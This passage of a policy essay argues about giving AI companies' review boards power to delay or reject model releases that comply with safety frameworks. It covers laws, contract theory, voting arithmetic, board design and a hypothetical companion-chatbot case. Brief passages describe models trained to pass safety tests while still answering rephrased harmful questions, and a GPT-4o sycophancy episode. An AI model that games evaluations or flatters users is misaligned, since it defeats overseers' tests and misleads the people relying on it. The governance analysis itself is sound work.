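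| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Following its own framework | Only if the framework gives the board that power |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Following its framework, with yearly audits from 2028 | Only if the framework gives the board that power |
| EU Code of Practice | Judging that systemic risks are acceptable | Yes, if the risks are systemic and unacceptable |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments | None |

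These laws don't prohibit a veto either. A company can comply with all of them and still decide not to release a model that passed its tests. The main obstacle is indirect. When the law holds a company to its own limits, the company may avoid writing strict ones, which leaves the board with less written policy to rely on.

The EU Code is most useful to a board that already exists, because someone at the company has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. A board with that job can refuse a release under the Code without claiming any special ethical authority. The state laws help more when the board's veto is already written into the company's framework. If executives overrode a refusal, the attorney general could seek a penalty, and in Illinois an auditor might discover the breach. The board itself couldn't sue for that penalty under SB 53, and the company could later remove the veto by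 changing its framework and publishing a justification.

OpenAI's undertakings to the two attorneys general support a veto more strongly than any of these laws, but they bind only OpenAI.

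## Should a review board be able to reject a compliant release?

Review boards differ in the reasons they may give for a refusal, and in what happens when someone more senior disagrees.

| Body | Grounds for refusal | Strength of power | Who can override | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards leave too much risk of severe harm | Advice | Chief executive or delegate | None public |
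| OpenAI's directors' committee | Safety and security concerns | Can halt a release | Not public | Two formal requests for delay, details unknown |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Risks outweigh benefits | Joint decision with the chief executive, perhaps a veto | No rule for disagreements | None public |
| Anthropic's board and Trust | Any, but only for reports relying heavily on marginal risk | Both must approve the report | Nobody named | None public |
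| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses reviewers | Injury, human rights, life opportunities | Binding conditions; advice on the hardest cases | Senior executives | Opposed face scans at police traffic stops |
| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Google's AI Principles | Decides on some releases | Not public | Only approvals are public |
| Axon's AI Ethics Board | Any ethical concern | Advice | Management | Voted against a Taser drone pilot; Axon announced a drone anyway |
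| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta's policies and values | Binding on single posts | Nobody, unless obeying could break the law | Regularly overturns decisions |
| Institutional review boards | Mainly unreasonable risk to participants | Veto | No official of the institution, though a federal department can waive the rule | One of 43 clinics in a study rejected it |

Boards that can act on broad grounds, such as Axon's and Meta's, mostly have weak powers, or strong powers over small matters. Institutional review boards have a strong power but can use it only on narrower grounds. OpenAI's directors' committee is the main exception, since it can apparently halt a flagship model over any safety or security concern.

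No AI developer in the table has disclosed a case in which a board refused a model release that executives wanted and the refusal held. GPT-6.1 Astra isn't such a case. In LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, OpenAI vice-president Tom Duff Gordon explains that the model "didn't refuse enough" and describes the decision as the company's.

A board's power to reject a compliant release matters only when executives want to go ahead, so examples of executives stopping bad releases don't show that boards can do without it.

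### Somebody has to decide what the policy leaves out

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, imagines a company that builds a power plant next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, the plant turns out to need low-ash coal. The contract doesn't mention ash, so the mine's owner may supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper to produce. The owner of an asset decides how to use it wherever the contract leaves the matter open. Hart calls this a residual control right.

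Safety frameworks have the same kind of gap. If a framework doesn't mention fraud and a new voice model can fake a kidnapping, somebody still has to decide whether to release the model. At most developers, this is the chief executive. Giving the decision to a review board would transfer some of the discretion the chief executive already has, rather than add discretion to a system that had run on rules.

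The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) explains that if a contract can't specify what the parties should do, it must specify who decides when they disagree. If a framework leaves this out, whoever already runs the company in effect decides.

Hart also gives a reason to be cautious about vetoes. If the power plant buys the mine, the mine's manager needs the new owner's permission to try her ideas, and he can use his veto to take some of the gains, so she has less reason to come up with any. A review board's veto could also discourage engineers, though probably less, because board members can't normally demand a share of the profits in return for their consent.

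This theory cannot establish that a review board is the right body, because it judges arrangements by how well they lead the parties to invest, and the people who might be defrauded with a voice model are not parties. VoxEU also points out that nearly all of Hart's recent work leaves residual control rights aside, after a technical critique by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. Somebody must still decide the cases the text omits, whether or not the rest of the theory holds. The reason for choosing a board has to come from its members' motives. An executive usually gains from a release, while a board member with no shares or bonus at stake does not.

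### When a rule is worth writing

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A rule settles in advance what people may do, while a standard leaves much of that to be decided later. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply.

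Suppose a precise safety rule takes 100 hours to write and one hour to apply to each release, while a standard takes ten hours to write and ten to apply. Both would take 110 hours over ten releases. A developer with three flagship models a year would spend 103 hours on the rule in the first year and 40 on the standard. Microsoft, with about 450 sensitive cases a year, would spend 550 hours on the rule and 4,510 on the standard, assuming one rule could fit them all.

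It therefore makes sense to write rules for questions that keep coming up, such as how to check a customer's identity, and to use judgement for those that may come up only once, which include many of the hardest questions about a frontier model.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule they can easily look up than a standard whose content is decided only after they act. A review board decides after engineers have trained the model but before the public can use it. If the engineers guessed wrong about what the board would accept, the company loses money, but the board can still prevent harm by rejecting the release.

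The company should write better rules, though these only cover dangers it has already thought of. Kaplow treats the level of detail in a law as a separate question from whether lawmakers settle its content in advance, and a rule can be as detailed as anyone likes. A company whose framework overlooks fraud could add a section on fraud. That is a good answer if a board refuses three models in a row for the same reason, but it doesn't help with the first model, when nobody knew to write the rule.

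### Aiming at the test, and late evidence

Even a complete list of dangers might not be enough, because developers know what the tests are. The Nobel Prize page describes a model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which employees neglect work that is hard to measure. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, for example, may spend too little time on creativity. Similarly, if an AI developer promotes staff for getting models through safety tests, they might train a model that refuses the kinds of question on the test but still answers the same questions in an unusual form.

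OpenAI made a related mistake with GPT-4o when it trained the model on users' ratings and then tested it partly on similar ratings. If a board can reject a model that passes every test, staff have less to gain from training models to pass the tests. They might try to please the board instead, but it's harder to train a model to satisfy people who can change their questions.

Evidence about a model can also arrive faster than a company can revise its policy. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, based partly on internal evaluations from the past few days. Revising a policy takes months. OpenAI was still rewriting its framework in September, and the second version of Google DeepMind's framework was seven months old when Flynn, King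 and Dragan (2025) announced the third.

OpenAI at least had a threshold that covered Astra's hacking ability. If a model showed an equally alarming ability that no threshold covered, a board that could only enforce the policy would have to wait for a new threshold, and the model might go on sale in the meantime.

A government body could intervene instead, but some of the best-informed ones have no power to do so. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the institute can't block a deployment it considers unsafe or require changes to the model, and developers can stop cooperating at any time.

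### The 2026 argument for binding vetoes

Sahoo and colleagues argue that AI ethics work produces plenty of knowledge about risks but gives nobody the authority to act on it. Institutions can then point to their paperwork as proof of responsibility, which they call ethics laundering. Sahoo and colleagues propose committees with a binding veto over the transfer and deployment of AI for military use and abusive surveillance. In one sample charter, a university's eight-member committee of researchers, ethicists, lawyers and community representatives has 30 days to decide and needs five votes to veto.

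Sahoo and colleagues propose a committee that could veto a release only if it met a trigger defined in advance, such as autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. This is a narrower power than the paper's title, which calls the veto a "governance primitive", might suggest. They reject an unrestricted veto because governments have used vague appeals to national security to suppress research. Their committee could stop a release that complied with company policy if it met a trigger, but it would have to allow the voice model, which meets none.

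The paper illustrates the argument with a small mathematical model. If *n* institutions share responsibility, and *α* is the chance that each one coordinates, the enforceable share of responsibility is *α*ⁿ⁻¹/*n*. With the default figures of six institutions and a 95% chance, this is about 13%. With the default figures for competition, each institution's restraint falls to 15% of the maximum. Multiplying these two percentages shows that, in the model, even perfect ethics paperwork prevents only about 2% of the harm.

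In Sahoo and colleagues' model, a veto by definition raises the enforceable share to 100% and restraint to whatever level the veto enforces. The model therefore shows how much a perfectly enforced veto would help, but not whether a real one would be enforced.

Their historical comparisons provide better evidence, although only one of the three closely resembles a company review board:

- The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and can decline to certify that a country is complying with its obligations. This is compliance review. The agency can't impose sanctions itself, so it refers violations to the UN Security Council, where powerful states can shield themselves and their allies.
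- Export controls can stop a company from selling listed technology abroad, and deliberate violations can lead to 20 years in prison. The decision belongs to a government, however, and the government has the courts and police to back it up.
- Institutional review boards are the closest match, though the paper acknowledges that they have no authority over harm to people outside the study.

The number of nuclear weapons states has grown from five to nine since 1970, when some forecasting models predicted more than 20 by the 1980s. Sahoo and colleagues attribute part of this slower spread to inspections. Even if they are right, inspections may not work as well for AI, because inspectors can track uranium from site to site, but nobody can track a model that way once its weights are public.

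### The case against the power

Board members may reject a release for bad reasons, such as a dislike of military customers or a friendship with someone at a rival company. Institutional review boards have reached different verdicts on the same study even though they apply a common federal rule, and a company board without such a rule would probably be less consistent. But a chief executive who decides alone can be just as arbitrary, and usually has more money at stake. The risk of bias justifies requiring a vote and written reasons, but it is a weak reason to leave every decision to the executive.

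Staff also need to know what they are working towards. Engineers who have spent a year meeting every requirement have a fair complaint if the board then objects to something nobody had mentioned. A board that sees only a few models a year will have few past decisions to guide engineers. Board members could reduce the surprise by looking at the model during training, but some will remain, because a board that can respond to unforeseen dangers can't announce all its objections beforehand.

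Another danger is that everyone relies on everyone else. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to do it. In the model by Sahoo and colleagues, adding a seventh institution without binding power reduces the enforceable share of responsibility from about 13% to 10.5%. A stop-only power reduces this problem because the executive still has to choose to release the AI model. She can't truthfully claim that the board ordered the release, though she can still claim that it didn't object.

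Letting the board reject compliant releases could make testers either more or less candid. A tester who writes that a model "feels off" takes little risk if her remark can't affect the launch. If the board can reject a release because of it, her manager may pressure her to leave it out. But testers also have little reason to record a worry that can't change anything. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could serve as a trusted contact for whistleblowers, which would let her bypass her manager, though they think this "could easily make things worse" if the company handled it badly.

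Capture by management is harder to deal with, because executives can weaken a board without touching its formal powers, by appointing agreeable members or controlling what members see. OpenAI's new programme for outside assessors is an example of the second problem, although the assessors are not a review board and have no veto. In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

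OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. Still, a review board with the same access might rarely learn of a reason to reject a release, even if it had an absolute veto. The board might even do harm, since the public would take its approval as a sign of an independent check.

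Sahoo and colleagues answer worries about capture by saying that the alternative to imperfect governance is no governance. That may be true of some military research, but a frontier release would still be subject to compliance review and a few legal duties even if the board had no veto.

Reviews and rejections could also make a company fall behind its rivals. Sahoo and colleagues expect a review to take 30 to 60 days, which they consider modest in research that lasts years, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its public successor only 75 days apart. They also point out that a universal system would burden everyone equally, but OpenAI's rivals would not have to wait for its board. If a rival released an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the rejection would cost OpenAI sales and prevent little harm. It is unclear how often this would happen. Companies with the most dangerous new models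 are often ahead of their rivals, which gives them more time.

Finally, a company could use a strong board as an excuse for a weak policy. If asked why its framework sets no limit on help with fraud, the company could answer that the board would notice. Outsiders can check a numerical limit, but not a judgement that board members make in private. A board that can only stop releases can't waive existing requirements, but it also can't make the company write new ones. Microsoft's police camera case is more encouraging, because the company later turned its objection into a rule.

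### How good does the board have to be?

The argument depends on how many compliant releases are unacceptable and how accurately the board identifies them. Suppose, using invented figures, that three out of 100 compliant releases are unacceptable, and that the board catches 60% of those three and wrongly stops 5% of the other 97. On average, it would stop 1.8 bad releases and 4.85 good ones, so nearly three-quarters of its refusals would be mistakes.

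The power can still be worth having if stopping a bad release prevents harm greater than about 2.7 times (4.85 ÷ 1.8) the cost of wrongly stopping a good one. If a wrongful stop costs $300 million, the average bad release would have to do about $800 million of harm. A chatbot that flatters people is unlikely to do that much, but a model capable of shutting down a country's hospitals could easily do more. Delaying a minor chatbot update may cost almost nothing, however, in which case preventing even modest harm would justify the power.

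The answer changes a lot with the error rates:

| Change to the example | Bad releases stopped | Good releases stopped | Harm averted must exceed the cost of a wrongful stop by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 4.85 | 2.7 |
| Board catches 90% of bad releases | 2.7 | 4.85 | 1.8 |
| Board catches 30% of bad releases | 0.9 | 4.85 | 5.4 |
| Board wrongly stops 1% of good releases | 1.8 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
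| Board wrongly stops 10% of good releases | 1.8 | 9.7 | 5.4 |
| Only one release in 100 is unacceptable | 0.6 | 4.95 | 8.3 |
| Ten releases in 100 are unacceptable | 6 | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Board stops 5% of releases at random | 0.15 | 4.85 | 32 |

Because most compliant releases are fine, the board can improve more by avoiding wrongful stops than by catching more bad releases. Catching all three bad releases would lower the factor only to 1.6, while cutting wrongful stops from 5% to 1% would lower it to about 0.5. Better compliance review makes the power to reject compliant releases harder to justify, because fewer bad releases then reach the board.

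The example assumes that executives would have released all three bad models. If they would have stopped one themselves, the board prevents only 1.2 bad releases instead of 1.8, and the factor rises to 4. The example also leaves out the time that review takes even when the board approves. If each of the 100 reviews does a twentieth as much harm as a wrongful stop, that adds 5 to the 4.85 and doubles the factor to about 5.5.

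The harm from bad releases is also very uneven. One disaster could outweigh every other loss in the table, so a board's catch rate is a poor measure of its value. A board that caught two embarrassing chatbots but missed one model that helped start an epidemic would have stopped two of three bad releases and still failed to prevent most of the harm. Most of that harm falls on people outside the company, so they gain the most when the board correctly rejects a release, while the company loses sales when the board is wrong. The power to reject compliant releases may therefore look like a bad bargain to shareholders even if it is worthwhile for society.

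Giving the board the power to reject compliant releases would also change how people behave. Engineers might fix problems earlier, in which case counting refusals would understate the board's value. They might instead hide bad results.

Nobody knows how often a board wrongly approves or wrongly stops a release, and the rate of wrongful stops would be especially hard to find out. The harm from a bad model that was approved may eventually show, but nobody learns what a stopped model would have done, so the members can't easily tell whether their rate of wrongful stops is 1% or 10%.

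## How the power can be limited

To prevent mistaken refusals, a company can restrict the review board's reasons for refusing a compliant release, how long it can delay one, and how many votes a refusal requires. Other rules protect the board from management, such as those on who appoints its members and what evidence they see. Schuett and colleagues think most of these choices depend heavily on the company, so there is no standard design to copy.

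### Grounds and proof

A company could list the permitted grounds for refusal in advance, as Sahoo and colleagues propose, or let the board refuse for any ethical reason. A closed list makes refusals predictable but leaves out unforeseen dangers, which are the main reason to give the board this power. Without a list, members could refuse a model just because they dislike the customer.

One compromise is to let the board reject a release over serious harm that the framework omits or underestimates, if the board explains whom the release would harm and how. The board could then reject the voice model that fakes kidnappings, but it could not reject a release because it dislikes the customer.

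Operators of licensed nuclear sites in Britain must have a safety committee to advise them. Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*, written for its inspectors, a committee comment counts as formal advice only if ignoring it could seriously affect nuclear safety or breach the site's licence. The operator must respond to formal advice, while other comments are just recorded in the minutes. With a similar rule, AI engineers wouldn't have to treat every doubt a review board raises as a threat to the launch.

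A company can reasonably require less proof for a delay than for a refusal. Suppose a bad release would do $300 million of harm, and refusing a good one would cost the same amount. Refusal is then worthwhile only if the release is more likely to be bad than good. But if a month's delay would settle the question and cost $30 million, the delay is worthwhile once the chance of a bad release exceeds 10%. Greater potential harm lowers the probability needed to justify either decision. If the harm would be $6 billion, a 5% chance would justify even a refusal.

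### Delay, veto and time limits

Executives will accept a board's power to delay a release more readily than a power to veto it, but they can wait for a delay to end. A company can combine the two powers by letting the board delay a release for 30 days and then decide whether to veto it.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. A 30-day hold would take up more than a quarter of that interval, but a much shorter one could turn the review into a formality. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argued that faster development can leave enough time to follow the review procedure but little to consider the substance. The study used public documents, so it can't show how often this happens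 inside the companies.

The rules must also specify what happens if the board misses its deadline. If the release then goes ahead, managers benefit from answering the board's questions slowly, but if it stays blocked, the board can stop it without ever giving reasons. It would be fairer to let the release go ahead, but to pause the countdown while the board waits for evidence it has requested.

A hold should depend on a few important conditions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) discusses a similar choice for companies that break their own frameworks. Even its most thorough approach delays certain actions only until the company complies in key areas, not all of them.

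Some releases can't wait for a full review, such as a fix for a flaw that criminals are already exploiting. British nuclear operators may set up a faster route for urgent safety proposals, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation doesn't let them use it for commercial convenience.

### Votes and meetings

Suppose a board has seven members, each of whom would object to 70% of bad releases and, mistakenly, to 20% of good ones. If they judge independently, the voting rule makes a large difference:

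| Votes needed to refuse | Bad releases stopped | Good releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly 100% | 79% |
| 4 | 87% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 65% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 8% | Almost none |

Raising the threshold from four votes to five prevents most of the mistaken refusals but lets through many more bad releases. Real board members read the same reports and influence each other, so a higher threshold would probably prevent fewer mistakes than the table shows. A company could require five votes for a refusal but only four for a hold, because a mistaken hold does less harm.

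Low attendance can also make a release harder to reject. If a refusal needs five votes and only five members attend, any one of them can prevent it. Schuett and colleagues warn that demanding voting rules can bias a board towards inaction, and if a board can only stop releases, inaction means the release goes ahead. They also point out that a board can't respond properly to an emergency if it can hold extra meetings only at the company's request.

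### Overrides and publication

If the chief executive can override the review board's refusal, the refusal is in effect only advice. A company can allow only its directors to override the board, or it can ban overrides altogether, as the Common Rule does by barring hospital and university officials from approving research that a review board has rejected. A ban protects correct refusals, but it also prevents the company from overruling the board when it wrongly refuses a release.

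Schuett and colleagues point out that an internal board's decisions are hard to make legally binding. They expect many companies to oppose a binding contract with an outside board because it would take so much power from them, and the law may limit how much power a company can transfer. In California, a veto written into the company's safety framework would have some legal backing.

Publicity can also discourage careless overrides. In British government departments, a senior official called the accounting officer must check that major plans meet standards such as value for money. If a minister wants to proceed with a plan that doesn't, the official should ask for a written order. The Institute for Government says the official then carries out the decision, but the minister is responsible for it. Since 2011, these orders have been presumed public unless they must stay confidential, according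 to *Ministerial Directions*, the government's collection of them. The institute found that ministers gave most of these orders for entirely legitimate reasons, so publishing one doesn't imply wrongdoing.

An AI company's directors could publish a signed order to release the model, together with the review board's objection. But publishing them after the release can't prevent harm. British nuclear operators must tell the regulator as soon as practicable if they intend to reject their safety committee's advice, and explain why. An AI company could also tell a regulator before release that it intends to overrule its review board, and explain why, including any details that would be dangerous to publish.

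### Appointment and removal

A bad choice of founding members can destroy a board. Google shut down its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council a week after announcing it, following protests about some of the members. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee should usually choose the founding members. If the board then chooses its own new members, the company can't gradually change the board's direction, but the board may keep picking people who agree with it. An outside check would help, such as the power of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to have a member removed from a nuclear safety committee by objecting to the appointment.

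Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation doesn't count members as independent if they benefit from the operator in any way beyond their committee fees. This rule excludes employees and consultants, and at an AI company it would exclude many of the people who know the models best. British nuclear committees can therefore include insiders, but at least one independent member must attend every meeting.

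Schuett and colleagues think that removing a member should require a special majority and a reason such as misconduct, and that nobody should lose their seat over how they decided a case. But even strong formal powers may not protect members. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recounts that the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 had to resign after internal criticism and a public outcry. *AI Behind Closed Doors* cites the same episode as a warning that an external board may fail if others can disband or overrule it.

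### Evidence and dissent

A board that reads only official reports depends on the people who write them. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company might withhold facts, supply them late or bury them in long documents. They recommend checking several sources against each other. Members could also attend research teams' meetings and look at the test data themselves.

Giving board members wider access to company files makes leaks more likely. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A company can reduce this risk by using secure reading rooms and recording who opens each file, while still letting members see more than a summary.

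According to Homewood and colleagues, staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers, but they may also censor themselves. The board should therefore be able to interview staff privately and record their concerns without naming them. Members who lose a vote should be able to attach a written dissent, and their nondisclosure agreements should let them take a serious concern to a regulator.

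### Written reasons and changes to the policy

In its written reasons, the board should identify the harm, the evidence for it, and what would change the members' minds. British nuclear operators must send the regulator a full record of each committee meeting within 14 days, which would also be a reasonable deadline for an AI company.

After the board rejects a release, the company should have a fixed period, say 60 days, to amend its framework or record why it won't. An amendment gives engineers a requirement they can read in advance, and the next similar model then goes through ordinary compliance review. But one refusal isn't always a good basis for a rule. If a product was unsafe because one supplier's age check didn't work, the company might reasonably replace the supplier and leave the framework alone. It should record that explanation so later board members can use the case as a precedent.

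The board should also comment on the wording of any amendment. Otherwise, management could respond to a refusal by writing a rule that expressly allows the same release.

### One body or two

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework itself is good enough. An acceptability judgement concerns a single release, so a board can refuse one model without concluding that the whole framework is inadequate. A company can combine this judgement with compliance review in several ways:

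| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One body does both | Members consider all the evidence together | They may present an ethical objection as a breach of policy |
| Two bodies act in sequence | Staff know which kind of objection they face | Review takes longer, and each body may leave a problem to the other |
| The framework forbids any release the board finds unacceptable | A refusal enforces the framework, which gives it more legal support | Nobody knows whether a release complies until the board decides |

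*AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes that a team write a report before a separate board decides on internal deployment. Splitting the work can weaken oversight, however. Frimpong argues that when engineers, lawyers, policy staff and managers share responsibility for oversight, it may be unclear who is accountable.

For a developer that releases a few flagship models a year, it is probably best to combine two reviews. Compliance staff would check the specific requirements, and the board would then decide separately, under a general clause in the framework, whether the release is acceptable. Two written findings make it harder to disguise an ethical objection as a breach, and the clause gives a refusal some basis in policy. The clause should let the board add to the specific requirements but never waive them. The company should also keep its thresholds, since it could easily use the clause as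 an excuse to drop them.

### What internal audit does

Internal auditors check whether a company's risk management works, and they report to the directors, not the executives. In the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing up risk management, product teams manage the risks they create, specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors check the whole arrangement. Schuett explains that directors need this help because they work part-time and rely on what executives tell them. For example, the chief risk officer might report that a model passed its tests, and the head of internal audit might warn the directors that the tests were flawed.

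Auditors should check the review board by asking whether members saw the required evidence, whether anyone with a conflict of interest voted, and whether the company disclosed every override. They shouldn't decide releases themselves, because they would then have to check their own decisions. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) describes a similar separation at the drug company AstraZeneca, which had a board to review high-risk uses of AI and also underwent an audit.

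Checking procedures takes relatively few resources, but it can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, which had documented procedures for handling risks and incidents before its 2017 data breach but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. An auditor should therefore look at the test results as well as the minutes. Schuett adds that senior managers can capture auditors too, and that few people have expertise in both AI and internal audit. At the time, none of the frontier AI developers seemed to have an internal audit function.

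### An AI companion that passes every catastrophic-risk test

A hypothetical company wants to sell an AI companion, a chatbot that remembers its users and offers them friendship. The company's framework contains the general clause described above. Its seven-member board can delay a compliant release for 30 days with four votes if it finds a plausible risk of serious harm, or reject the release with five votes if it finds that harm likely.

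Compliance staff test the AI companion and find it below every threshold for weapons, hacking and AI research, so they record that the release complies. They don't mention emotional dependence, which the framework doesn't cover.

The board then looks at an eight-week pilot in which 10,000 adults used the companion and 10,000 used an ordinary chatbot. The researchers called users dependent if they spent more than four hours a day with the product and saw their friends less than before. Each group included 400 vulnerable users, who had said beforehand that they were depressed or very lonely. Of these, 36 (9%) became dependent in the companion group and 20 (5%) in the chatbot group.

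With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be from 0.5 to 7.5 percentage points. The company expects five million customers. If 4% of them are equally vulnerable, as in the pilot, the companion would make about 8,000 more people dependent than the ordinary chatbot would, though the number could be from 1,000 to 15,000.

The board votes five to two to hold the release. It accepts in writing that the release complies with company policy, but finds a plausible risk of serious harm to vulnerable users. It asks for those users' week-by-week results and an analysis of which features the dependent users responded to. Members also interview the researchers without a manager present.

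The company answers on day 20. Dependence was still rising in the last week of the pilot. The researchers suspect the companion's unprompted messages, such as "I missed you today", are the cause, because dependent users often opened the app after getting one. The company offers to add reminders to take a break. It also points out that 60% of the vulnerable users felt less lonely, and argues that adults should be free to choose.

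On day 28 the board votes five to two to refuse the release. The majority now thinks harm is likely and doubts that reminders would help much if the messages are the cause. It offers to reconsider a version without the messages. The two dissenters write that the pilot was small and that the companion comforted most of the people the board wants to protect.

The chief executive asks the company's nine directors to override the refusal. The company's rules require a majority at least as large as the review board's five out of seven, which means seven directors. Only six vote for the override, so the refusal stands. With a seventh vote, they could have ordered the release, but only after sending the regulator both sides' reasons and publishing a signed order.

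The company removes the messages and drafts a new rule for companions. The first draft forbids a release if the companion raises dependence among vulnerable users by more than five percentage points in a pilot. The board objects because the version it refused would have passed. The company and the board settle on a limit of two points and a pilot with at least 2,000 vulnerable users in each group, enough to measure the difference to within about one and a half points. The redesigned companion passes and goes on sale about four months late. Compliance staff will check the next companion against the new rule.

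### How the same procedure fails

Now suppose the chief executive appoints the board's members for one-year terms and replaced two of them after they opposed an earlier product. If both new members vote to release the companion, the votes for a hold fall from five to three, one short of the four required, and the original version goes on sale immediately. Nobody has broken a rule, and the minutes record an ordinary vote at a proper meeting.

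Management can get the same result from an independent board by controlling the evidence. A product manager could give members only the overall results for the 10,000 people in each half of the pilot. The 16 extra cases among vulnerable users would then raise the rate of dependence by 0.16 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every figure would be accurate, and the members would see no reason to ask for more.

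A researcher could warn the board in confidence, but only if she knew what its members had seen. An internal auditor could also find the omission by comparing the board's papers with the full pilot data. But Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid review would take six to eight weeks, by which time the companion might have millions of users.
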